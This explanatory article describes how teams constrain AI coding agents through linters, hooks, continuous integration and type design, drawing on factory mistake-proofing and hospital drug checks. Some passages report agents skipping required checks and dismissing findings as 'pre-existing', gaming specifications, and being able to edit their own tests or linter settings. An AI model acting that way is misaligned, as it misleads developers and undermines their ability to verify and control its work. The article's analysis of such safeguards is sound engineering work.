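# Constraining AI coding agents by redesigning the codebase they work in

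## What does it mean to constrain a coding agent through its codebase?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges the task done. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. These agents produce a lot of working code, but they also repeat certain mistakes, such as building a database query in an unsafe way or making one part of a program depend on another part that it shouldn't. A team that keeps finding the same mistake can ask the agent to stop making it. The team can also arrange the code, and the tools around it, so that code with the mistake fails to compile, run or merge into the shared project. A rule that tools enforce in this way is a constraint, while one that is only written down for the agent to read is an instruction.

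The same rule can be an instruction or a constraint, depending on whether a program enforces it. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) gives the example of a project whose core package must not import anything from its user-interface package. In a text file, this rule is an instruction, which an agent may miss or ignore. It becomes a constraint when a program checks every import statement and rejects the forbidden ones. Kearns recommends enforcing rules with a program wherever possible and keeping the text file for knowledge that the agent cannot get from the code.

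### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. A program wrapped around the model does that, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's program works.

The program first assembles a prompt from the agent maker's general instructions, a list of tools the model can request (such as running a shell command), the folders the agent may write to, any instructions from the user or the project, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. When the model produces a message without a tool call, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

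Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the cycle with a request to fix failing tests. Claude might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, rather than following a script. The software around the model can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the smallest, mini-SWE-agent, needs only about 100 lines of Python.

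Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information about a project that has entered the prompt during the session. Command output enters the prompt as text, just as instructions do, so when a checker rejects an edit, its error message also gives the model information for choosing the next step. When a long session approaches the prompt's size limit, the program replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost.

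The model also decides when the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". That belief may be wrong, and a check the agent can skip gives little protection against such mistakes.

### Three ways to change what an agent does

A team that wants a coding agent to behave differently can change the text given to the agent, the model that runs it, or the project it works on.

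Anybody who can type a request or edit a text file can instruct an agent. An instruction takes minutes to write and applies from the next session at the latest, but it works only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that Claude usually follows written rules but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. Anthropic calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen.

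Training uses examples or rewards to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The company that develops a model does most of this training, for all its customers at once. Some customers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples, but access is shrinking. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing agent-written code, noted after the May announcement that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud platforms. Teams can also fine-tune open models, whose weights anyone can download.

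Changing the codebase requires only the right to merge changes, which the team that owns the code already has, and no access to the model's weights. A rule built into the codebase also stays in force when the team switches to another model or when a person writes the code. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) that some projects are easier to constrain than others, because a strongly typed language comes with a type checker and a tool can enforce clear module boundaries. Such controls are hardest to build in old codebases with years of accumulated shortcuts, which need them most.

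### The basic tools and when they act

The tools that enforce constraints are mostly older than coding agents. Programmers built them to catch each other's mistakes and their own.

The exception is the rules file, which holds instructions and enforces nothing. It is a text file in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads when it starts. AGENTS.md began as OpenAI's format for Codex, and *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Claude Code among the products that have since adopted it. The format has no required sections. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats the contents of rules files as "context, not enforced configuration".

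A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and reports patterns that its rules forbid, such as an unused variable. Each report that a line or file breaks a rule is called a finding. A type checker also works without running the code, and verifies that the program uses each value only in ways its declared type allows. For example, it reports an error if the code divides a customer's name by two. A test runs part of the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A structural test is an automated test of how the code is organised, such as which modules may import which, and does not check whether the program computes the right answers.

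These checks run after an edit. By Böckeler's account they take milliseconds to seconds, fast enough to run on every change while the agent is still working. An agent can run them as ordinary commands, as Claude does in the failing-tests example, but then it has to choose to run them. A team can remove that choice with a hook, a command that another program runs automatically at a fixed moment. Claude Code has hooks that run a linter after each file edit, and others that inspect a command before it executes and can block it. Git, which most teams use to keep the history of their code, has a hook that runs before each commit (a saved set of changes) and blocks the commit if a check fails.

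Continuous integration, which comes later, is a service that builds the project and reruns the checks whenever somebody sends changes to the shared repository. The team can block merges until the checks pass. The service runs outside the agent's own loop, often after the agent has declared the task done, though a failure can send the agent back to work. Slower checks also belong here, such as Böckeler's example of mutation testing, in which a tool introduces small faults into the code to see whether the tests fail.

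The software architect Chris Richardson describes a working arrangement of these layers in *GenAI-based development platform* (2026). A written checklist tells Claude Code to run a linter, a type checker and several other tools before every commit. Richardson found that the agent often skipped the checklist or argued that the problems the tools found were "pre-existing" or acceptable. So he put most of the same checks into a Git hook, ran checks again in continuous integration in case the agent got around the hook, and added an automated review that can block a merge. Of these layers, only the checklist relies on the agent to follow instructions. He left the checklist's search for unused code out of the hook because the agent has to interpret the results before acting on them.

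That exception points to a limit on what a team can turn into a constraint. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, uses "verifier" only for feedback that gives a pass or fail verdict suitable for blocking a change, such as tests, type checks and linters. Reviewers' comments and reports of failures in live use can inform the next attempt, but they don't give a verdict that a machine could use to block a merge.

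### How the idea reached coding agents

Developers constrain agents through the codebase because changing a situation can work better than exhorting whoever is in it. Shigeo Shingo applied this idea to factories, and Donald Norman to product design, long before anyone applied it to language models. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, is an early statement of the idea for agents. An appendix advises developers to "poka-yoke" (Japanese for "mistake-proofing") their tools by changing the arguments so that mistakes are harder to make.

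Their example comes from an agent they built for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. One of its tools accepted relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current directory. Once the agent had moved to another directory, the same path pointed somewhere else, and the model made mistakes. Schluntz and Zhang changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the root of the file system, so the model no longer had to keep track of its current directory. They report that the model then used the tool "flawlessly", but they give no counts.

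They redesigned the agent's own equipment. In early 2026 developers began to write about the repository in the same way, under the name "harness engineering". Mitchell Hashimoto's blog post of 5 February, *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026), uses the phrase for a habit: whenever an agent makes a mistake, "engineer a solution such that the agent never makes that mistake again". This can mean adding a line to AGENTS.md or writing a program, such as a script that runs a chosen subset of the tests. He reports that the lines in the rules file of one project, the terminal program Ghostty, almost completely ended the bad behaviour that had prompted them. This is one developer's impression of one project, and it supports the use of instructions as much as tools.

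Six days later OpenAI published *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. Ryan Lopopolo's team enforced the architecture with custom linters and structural tests, and when a written rule proved insufficient, they would "promote the rule into code". The post spread the term, although it contains the word "harness" only once by the count of Böckeler (2026), in a memo also titled *Harness Engineering* and written within the week. Böckeler guessed that OpenAI had picked the word up from Hashimoto. She also noted that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and that the post included little about verifying whether the product did what it should.

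Sources disagree about who coined the term. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits Viv Trivedy, who wrote about agents for the software company LangChain. Barbaste and colleagues say that Hashimoto used it first, "in passing", and that Trivedy defined it, though Hashimoto's post does explain what he means by it. The noun "harness" is much older. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces it from the gear worn by a draught horse to the test harness (the scripts that run code under controlled conditions), and then to the software layer that turns a language model into an agent.

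In that last sense, a harness is everything in an agent except the model, including the loop, the tools and prompt management, so it covers far more than the codebase. Böckeler separates the part that the agent's maker builds from an outer part that users build for their own project. Constraints in the codebase belong to the outer part. They also meet de Macedo's condition that a harness include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

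Agent makers have been making a similar change in their own products. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight agents in April and again in July 2026, and found that policy on agent behavior had moved from prompts into configuration. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who let a system improve an agent's harness automatically. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and the software between model and tools, and not from the system prompt alone. This suggests that tooling may help a team in ways that written instructions alone do not, but Lin and colleagues varied the agent's harness and not the repository it worked in.

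### A refund service with four rules

Suppose a company runs a small service that pays customer refunds. The web layer receives requests, the service code decides what to do with them, and the data layer reads and writes order and payment records. The team lets a coding agent maintain the service and has four rules for the code.

1. Database queries must be parameterised: the program passes values such as a customer's name to the database separately from the text of the query, so that nobody can smuggle a command in by typing it into a form.
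2. Service code must not print to the console. Messages go to the company's logging system, where staff can search them.
3. The data layer must not import the web layer, so that the team can change the web pages without touching the code that handles the records.
4. A refund must be one that the company's policy allows.

Each of the four fits on one line of a rules file, where an agent could read it, but tools can enforce some more fully than others.

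## What does mistake-proofing in factories and design teach about errors?

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, began applying the term poka-yoke to factory work in the 1960s. He distinguished errors from defects. A worker who leaves out a part has made an error, but no defect results if somebody notices and puts the part in. In *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, Grout and Downs quote Shingo's claim, from his 1986 book, that errors will not become defects if "feedback and action take place at the error stage".

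One of Shingo's early examples involves assembling a small device with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers sometimes forgot a spring. In Shingo's new procedure, the worker counted two springs into a dish before starting. If a spring was left in the dish at the end, the worker knew one was missing from the device and could fix it at once. Grout and Downs observe that such mistake-proofing devices work well against oversights and omissions, where a manager might otherwise tell people to "be more careful". According to its publisher, Shingo's book *Zero Quality Control* includes 112 of these devices, most of which cost less than $100 to put in place.

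### When to check

Shingo also distinguished inspections by timing and purpose. Judgment inspection sorts finished products into good and bad, and he cautioned against relying on it. Informative inspection feeds results back to the people doing the work so they can prevent the next defect. In this kind of inspection, the next workstation can check what it receives, or workers can check their own output, which is faster. Source inspection, which Shingo considered the ideal, checks before the operation whether the conditions for good work exist.

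Grout and Downs illustrate source inspection with a machine at General Motors that welded nuts onto sheet-metal panels. The nuts were fed in from below, where the operator could not see them. If the feed jammed, the machine ran anyway, and sometimes nobody noticed the missing nut until a worker tried to bolt a part onto the already welded car. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode so that it touched the nut. If the nut was missing, no current flowed through the wire and the machine did not run.

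The refund service could have all of these inspections. A reviewer who rejects a finished change is doing judgment inspection. Continuous integration resembles a check at the next workstation, and a linter that runs after each edit resembles a worker checking their own output. The closest match to source inspection is a database function that accepts a customer's name only as a separate value, so that nobody can paste it into the query text. The match is loose because a type checker reports a bad call only after the agent has written it, though still before the query can reach the database.

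Grout and Downs dispute some of Shingo's claims. He criticised statistical process control, which inspects samples of output at intervals, for reacting too slowly. They reply that faster feedback does not guarantee a correction, which depends on the commitment of workers and managers. They also judge sampling more effective for defects that come from variation in a measurement, such as a length drifting from its target. A refund page that gets a little slower every week is a similar problem in software, because each edit may look fine on its own.

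### Stopping, warning and detecting

Shingo's control devices stop the process when they detect an error, while his warning devices only draw attention to it. The encyclopedia entry *Poka Yoke* recommends control devices for fast mass production, where a machine could make a lot of scrap before anybody reacted to a warning. A warning is enough where an error wastes little time or material, as long as somebody investigates it promptly.

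Shingo also grouped the devices by how they detect an error:

- The contact method tests a physical property such as shape or size. A steel pin on a fixture, for example, keeps a wrongly placed part from fitting.
- The fixed-value method checks a number. A counter can confirm that a worker has made every spot weld on a piece.
- The motion-step method checks that the worker has followed the prescribed steps. An assembly station could have a sensor over each parts bin and hold the product back until the worker has reached into every bin in order.

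Most lint rules and type checks, like the contact method, examine the form of what the agent wrote, so they are poor at detecting what it left out. One remedy, based on the fixed-value method, is to compare the code with a complete list. For example, a structural test can list every web address at which the refund service accepts requests and fail if any lacks a permission check.

### Slips and mistakes

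Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) applies a similar approach to the errors people make with products. Norman argues that when people err, the designer should change the system to make the error impossible or at least less harmful. He and the psychologist James Reason divided human error into slips and mistakes.

In a slip, the person has the right goal but does something other than what they intended. Norman once poured milk into his coffee and then put the coffee cup in the refrigerator. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the goal or plan is wrong. One of Norman's examples is the Gimli Glider, a Boeing 767 that had to make an emergency landing after somebody computed the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms.

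Slips are usually easier to discover than mistakes, because the result differs from what the person meant to do, although a forgotten step is hard to notice because it leaves nothing to see. Mistakes are harder to discover because every action matches the plan, and checking the actions carefully can increase confidence in a bad plan. Norman's example is the dialog box that asks for confirmation before a window closes. It helps somebody who pressed the wrong key, but somebody who meant to close a window and has the wrong one selected will probably click "yes" without reading.

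Norman can tell his own slips from his mistakes by consulting his intentions, but nobody can consult a coding agent's, so for agents the distinction has to rest on the task and the surrounding code. Suppose an agent writes ten queries for the refund service, passing the customer's name separately in nine and pasting it into the query text in the tenth. That looks like a slip, and a linter can find it. If the agent instead writes a tidy, well-tested function that pays refunds for 60 days after a purchase when company policy allows 30, that is a mistake, and a linter can't detect it unless somebody has written the policy in a form a program can check.

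However, tools can catch both slips and mistakes, provided the error leaves a mark that a program can recognise. An agent might plan to have the data layer import the web layer to reuse a function that formats dates. This plan is a mistake, but a structural test catches it easily because it requires a forbidden import statement. An agent that has the right policy in its prompt but types 60 instead of 30 has made a slip, and no general-purpose checker would catch it.

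Norman's idea of a sensibility check could partly enforce the refund policy. He is amazed that hospital equipment will accept a radiation dose a thousand times larger than normal, and he proposes that a bank's software query any transfer far above the customer's usual amounts. The refund service could likewise refuse to pay back more than the customer paid. This would stop absurd refunds, but not plausible ones that the policy forbids.

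### Forcing functions

Norman's strongest remedy is the forcing function, a constraint under which failure at one stage prevents the next step. He describes three kinds. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order, as when a microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door. A lock-in keeps an activity going until the user has done what is needed, as when a program prompts the user to save a document before closing it. A lockout keeps people away from danger. In many American public buildings, a barrier on the ground-floor stairs stops people fleeing a fire from running past the exit into the basement.

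The table applies these ideas, and Shingo's, to the refund service.

| Idea | Example outside software | Equivalent in the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the wrong option | A plate with asymmetrical screw holes fits only one way round | An unrepresentable value: the type for a refund amount cannot hold a negative number |
| Stop the process | The welding machine stays idle without a nut | The build stops when the data layer imports the web layer |
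| Warn | A light comes on at the machine | The linter reports a print statement, the build continues and the warning scrolls past |
| Interlock | The microwave loses power when the door opens | Nobody can merge a change until the tests have passed |
| Lock-in | A prompt appears before unsaved work closes | A hook sends the agent back to work if it tries to finish while a test fails |
| Lockout | A barrier blocks the basement stairs | The agent's account cannot write to live payment records |

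Forcing functions get in the way of normal use, and Norman warns that people will disable the ones that annoy them. Trains in several countries have a switch or pedal that the driver must hold down, so that the train stops if the driver collapses, but some drivers tied or weighted it down. People also tape over the lights of annoying alarms and disconnect the sound. Norman admires the barrier on the stairs because it is noticeable enough to make people realise where they are, but not so obstructive that they prop it open.

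### Evidence from hospitals

The General Motors account describes a device but doesn't give defect counts from before and after its introduction. Hospitals have published better measurements, mostly of systems that check drugs.

In one such system, a nurse scans barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the doctor's order. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports on an academic medical centre that was introducing barcode checks together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched 14,041 administrations. Excluding doses given early or late, they saw errors in 11.5% of administrations on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Transcription errors, which had affected 6.1% of orders, disappeared.

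This was a non-randomised before-and-after study, so other changes on the units may have contributed. Still, transcription errors probably vanished because staff no longer copied orders by hand. If so, removing a step eliminated its errors, while checking a step removed fewer than half.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in Philadelphia that tested something closer to a hard stop. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to one of two groups. The trial concerned orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, as was already the practice. In the other group, the ordering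 system blocked the order and displayed an alert that explained how to proceed. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering one particular medical reason, preventing a type of pneumonia.

The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

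But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two had to wait for warfarin, one for three days, and the other two did not get the antibiotic when they should have. The patients' records showed no specific harm from the delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled.

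Ordinary warnings, which a clinician can click away, seem to do much less. At one academic medical centre, clinicians accepted only 4% of the warnings that about 40,000 drug orders triggered over seven months. However, the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most of the studies it covered fell short of its quality criteria. For example, only two of the 13 randomised trials kept the people enrolling participants from knowing which group the next one would join.

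### How staff get around a check

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses at five hospitals used barcode checks and identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards or their belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristband. Others scanned one package several times instead of scanning each one, or muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. At four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded in one month.

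Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of this, including torn labels, dead batteries, wristbands that patients had chewed, and carts too large to fit into the room. Most of it had little to do with laziness. In more than three-quarters of medication overrides with a usable reason, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan. In these cases the system blocked the nurse because of an equipment fault, whether or not the drug was the right one. A more recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, also found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical routines can undermine the benefits.

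The override logs may undercount workarounds, since a nurse who scans a copied wristband leaves a record that looks normal. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), observers watched 5,793 administrations in Dutch hospitals. They saw workarounds in 66% of them, and the odds of an error were about three times higher in those cases. This doesn't prove that workarounds cause errors, because a rushed nurse might be more prone to both. The most common error, at 78%, was an omitted dose, which a scanner cannot detect if nobody scans the drug.

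A check can also make people less careful. Koppel and colleagues found staff who no longer compared the label with the order because they relied on the alarm. Norman describes the same problem with human inspectors, who may relax when they know others will check the same gauges. A developer reviewing an agent's change could easily become less careful once every automated check has passed, even though the checks never covered the refund policy.

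### How far the analogy carries

Like nurses and doctors, coding agents read messages, adapt to them and sometimes bypass checks, which makes hospital staff a better comparison for them than a factory jig. But agents also differ from hospital staff, so not every lesson transfers.

A jig that rejects a part shows only that the part doesn't fit, but a checker's error message can also state the rule and the approved alternative. Norman advises designers to help people complete an action properly instead of merely rejecting it, and this advice seems to suit agents well. The alert in the Philadelphia trial helped in this way by stating which drug to discontinue so that the order could go through.

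The findings on ignored warnings apply less well to coding agents. Clinicians dismiss alerts partly out of fatigue, after seeing too many that don't matter, and there is no reason to expect a language model to accept alerts at the same rate. Agents do ignore warnings, though. Richardson's, for example, dismissed problems as "pre-existing". That experience with agents, rather than the medical evidence, is a reason to make the build fail when an important rule is broken.

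The factory comparison is stronger because agents work fast. An agent that finds an unsafe query in the refund service may copy its pattern into every query it writes, perhaps in several sessions at once, before anybody has read a warning. For fast production lines like this, the encyclopedia entry recommends stopping. But a faulty constraint spreads just as fast. If every query has to go through one approved function and that function has a bug, the agent will build the bug into the whole service, much as a badly cut jig spoils every part.

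Shingo's devices also depend on repetition. Factory workers perform the same weld thousands of times and know exactly what a good one looks like. Programmers try not to write the same thing twice, so much of what they ask an agent for is new. Mistake-proofing fits the parts of their work that recur, such as querying the database, logging a message or importing a module. The first three rules of the refund service cover these. Mistake-proofing fits the fourth rule badly, because each new product or promotion may change what counts as a correct refund.

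The comparison is weakest where an agent works against the check. Workers on Shingo's assembly line had no reason to get around the dish of springs, but a nurse can get around a scanner by scanning a copied wristband, and the scanner then confirms the right patient whoever is in the bed. An agent can also meet a check as literally stated while missing its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Unlike the nurse, it can often change the check itself, because the tests and the linter's settings are usually files in the repository it is editing. A team therefore needs a lockout that keeps the agent from changing the checks. Norman's theory offers little guidance here because he deliberately leaves intentional violations out of his account of error.

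The Philadelphia trial's lesson about exceptions does carry over. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example of a good use was blocking an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. In the refund service, a ban on printing to the console has at least one reasonable exception, for reporting that the logging system itself has failed to start. A hard stop on printing therefore needs an approved way around it, just as the clinicians could phone the pharmacy. There is no comparable reason to paste a customer's name into the text of a query, so the team can make that impossible without blocking legitimate work.

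## Which errors can types and restricted interfaces make impossible?

A team can design types and functions so that code containing a certain error does not compile. An agent can still write that code, but it never reaches a customer. This is the strongest kind of constraint because it applies to all code added later, whereas a test covers only the cases its author thought of.

### States that the types cannot express

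The slogan "make illegal states unrepresentable" comes from Yaron Minsky of Jane Street, a trading firm that writes much of its software in the language OCaml. Jane Street's *Effective ML Revisited* reproduces the code from a guest lecture at Harvard, and Minsky's *OCaml for the Masses* explains the main example, a record that describes a network connection.

The first version of the record has one field for the state (connecting, connected or disconnected), one for the server, and five optional fields. Each optional field makes sense in only one state; a session identifier, for example, belongs to an established connection. The time and number of the last ping (a short message that checks whether the other side is still there) must be both present or both absent. The types enforce none of this. Three states and five fields that may each be filled or empty give 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations, of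 which only four are legal.

Minsky's second version gives each state its own record, with only the fields that state needs. The connecting record holds the time of the attempt, the disconnected record holds the time of disconnection, and the connected record holds the session identifier and an optional pair for the last ping. These types allow exactly the four legal combinations. Programmers no longer have to document, test and remember the rules, because code that breaks them doesn't compile. In the refund service, the same technique would stop an agent from recording a rejected refund with a payment date.

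Types like these also help catch omissions, which most checks miss. When a function handles the cases of such a type separately, the OCaml compiler reports any case the function leaves out. Minsky demonstrates this with a function that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. His Python version fails when it reaches the end of the list. The OCaml version contains nearly the same bug, but the compiler warns about it and identifies the forgotten case, a list with one element. If the refund service later gains a state for refunds under review, the compiler can identify every function that doesn't handle it, except those with a catch-all branch.

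Minsky does not oversell the method, and writes that OCaml's type system is "helpless against many bugs".

### Parsing at the boundary

Programs receive most of their data from outside, as text that could contain anything. In *Parse, don't validate*, Alexis King (2019) distinguishes two ways of checking it. A validator checks the data and returns nothing, so the rest of the program has no record of the check. A parser makes the same check but returns a value of a more precise type, which serves as that record.

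King's example is a Haskell program that reads a list of folders from its settings and uses the first one. The start-up code checks that the list isn't empty, but the ordinary list type doesn't record this, so later code has to handle an empty list again by raising an error that "should never happen". If somebody removes the first check, the program still compiles, but that error can now occur. King therefore switches to the type NonEmpty, which consists of one element plus a possibly empty list of others. The start-up code can't produce a NonEmpty value without handling the empty case. If somebody removes that check, the start-up code's return type has to change, and the code that uses the first folder no longer compiles.

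A similar change makes a check impossible to forget. Suppose a function raises an error if a list of key-value pairs contains the same key twice. The program still compiles if a programmer forgets to call it. If the function instead returns a map, a data structure that cannot hold duplicate keys, and the next step accepts only a map, then leaving out the call causes a compile error.

King advises doing this at the system's boundary, before the program acts on any of the data. Otherwise the checks end up scattered through the code, and the program may act on part of a request before detecting that the rest is invalid. For example, the refund service might mark an order as refunded before detecting that the customer's account number is missing a digit.

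Some rules are hard to build into the shape of the data. Wayne, in *Constructive vs Predicative Data*, contrasts data that cannot take an invalid form with data that a yes-or-no function has to check. For rules that need such a function, like keeping a number within a range, King suggests hiding the type's internals so that other code can obtain a value only through a function that checks it. The type for non-negative refund amounts would work this way.

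The team can use the same method to enforce part of its fourth rule, that company policy must allow every refund. The function that pays out money could accept only an "approved refund", a type that only the policy function can create. An agent that adds a new refund page then cannot skip the policy check. The code would still pass type checking whether the policy function allowed refunds for 30 days or for 60.

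### The query rule in code

The service's first rule is that values such as a customer's name go to the database separately from the text of the query. Suppose the service is written in Go and an agent has produced this function:

```go
func FindOrders(db *sql.DB, name string) (*sql.Rows, error) {
	return db.Query("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
}
```

The database function `db.Query` accepts any string. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the name field, the database treats `OR '1'='1` as part of the command and returns everyone's orders. This is called SQL injection, after the query language SQL. A check inside `db.Query` could not reliably detect it. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a report from Google's security engineers, points out that a string is only a sequence of characters and carries no record of where they came from.

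The team can instead put the database behind a package of its own, here called `safedb`, with a query function that doesn't accept ordinary strings:

```go
package safedb

type queryText string // lower-case: other packages cannot use this name

func (d *DB) Find(text queryText, values ...any) (*sql.Rows, error) {
	return d.conn.Query(string(text), values...)
}
```

Go automatically treats text written out in the source code as `queryText` where the function asks for it, but it doesn't do this for a string that the program assembles while running. The correct call therefore compiles, with a question mark where the name belongs:

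```go
db.Find("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

If the agent pastes the name into the query as before, the build stops with a message like this:

```
cannot use "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
(value of type string) as safedb.queryText value in argument to db.Find
```

The agent can't convert the string, because code outside `safedb` can't use the name `queryText`. The message doesn't explain the rule, so a comment above `Find` should say that values go after the query. Kern's version, `TrustedSqlString`, also lets code build a query from several pieces, for example to add an optional date filter, as long as every piece is fixed text from the source code.

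An agent can still easily bypass `safedb` by importing Go's standard database package and calling the old function directly, so a second check has to reject that import everywhere except inside `safedb`. Google runs such checks during compilation or before a merge, and Kern wants the error message to name the safe alternative. He considers this more effective than security training because the guidance appears when the developer needs it. If a module has a good reason to use the unrestricted function, experts review it and add it to a central list of exceptions. Kern says a simple text search can serve as the check in a small repository.

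Kern bases the method on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the standard notation, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before the program runs statement S, then Q holds afterwards. In the refund service, S sends the query, and P is the condition that the query consists only of text the developers wrote. If the function accepts any string, P has to be ensured separately at every call. When a caller builds the query from text it received, that text has to be checked in the caller's own callers too. In a service with 300 queries, an agent has at least 300 chances to get this wrong. If P is instead a property of the type, the type checker confirms it at every call, and a person only has to read `safedb` to verify that every value of the type satisfies P.

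### Google's record

Google has used interfaces like this for more than a decade. Kern reports that nobody has found a SQL injection vulnerability in that time in the hundreds of applications that use them. Google handles cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own script in another visitor's browser, in much the same way. Wang, Bangert and Kern describe how Google replaced, across the company, the browser functions that allow these attacks with safe ones. According to Kern, hundreds of web applications built on the hardened frameworks together average less than one report of cross-site scripting a year, and Google Photos has never had one.

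These figures come from the team that built the interfaces, cover only reported cases, and have no control group. But SQL injection still ranks high on industry lists of the most dangerous weaknesses, so careful programming alone is unlikely to have kept hundreds of applications free of it for ten years.

In C and C++, a small mistake can make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch, such as memory past the end of a list. Attackers can often use such errors to run their own code. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, prevent nearly all of these errors through checks by the compiler or while the program runs. The team behind Android, Google's mobile operating system, began to favour these languages for new code around 2019. Kern reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android*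 that the share then fell below 20% for the first time.

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other kinds became more common. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has a thousand times fewer of them for its size than its C and C++ code. Google also had to undo Rust changes only a quarter as often, and reviewers spent 25% less time on them. Engineers chose which parts to write in Rust, though, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of work or the people who did it.

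### What type checkers catch in code that models write

Google developed its interfaces for human programmers. Language models make some errors that people rarely make, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) studied these "library hallucinations", in which code relies on a nonexistent library, function or parameter, or passes a library the wrong type of data. They gave six models three sets of Python problems that require outside libraries. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used a library feature that doesn't exist.

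These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents, because the models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open ones, and each had to answer in one attempt without running anything. The checker results are more useful.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on the answers. They also used the libraries' documentation to build a grammar that accepts only calls to functions that exist. (A grammar can also restrict the model while it is writing, which Livshits (2026) recommends for security rules in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*.) Across models and problem sets, the static tools detected 14% to 85% of the hallucinations. Pyright generally found the most. It flagged 55% to 70% of the answers with any kind of error on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, but only 16% to 41% on BigCodeBench, whose problems draw on 139 libraries.

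Many reports were false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 answers that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error, so a team that blocked every merge with such a finding would mostly block good code.

The researchers examined 600 of the hallucinations by hand to estimate how many a better tool could catch without running the code. They put the upper limit at 77% for DS-1000, 70.5% for a set called ODEX, and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. Existing type checkers fell well short of these limits. On DS-1000 they flagged 56.7% of the sample, but only 37.6% for the right reason. On BigCodeBench they flagged 23%, but only 10% for the right reason.

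Some of the errors that a type checker misses depend on data it doesn't have, such as a table column that mixes several types. In other cases the request didn't specify the input type, so the model wrote code for one kind of table and the test supplied another. Some failures came from mistakes in the benchmarks' tests. A model may also choose a negative number for a setting that must be positive, although a team could prevent that in its own code with a stricter type.

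The errors that tools could catch but miss mostly involve types that change as the program runs. For example, averaging one column of a table produces a different type of result from averaging two. Type descriptions in Python libraries are also incomplete. One function needs a flat list, but its type description omits this requirement, so both checkers accept a list of pairs. A team can't do much about the descriptions in outside libraries, but it can write complete ones for its own code.

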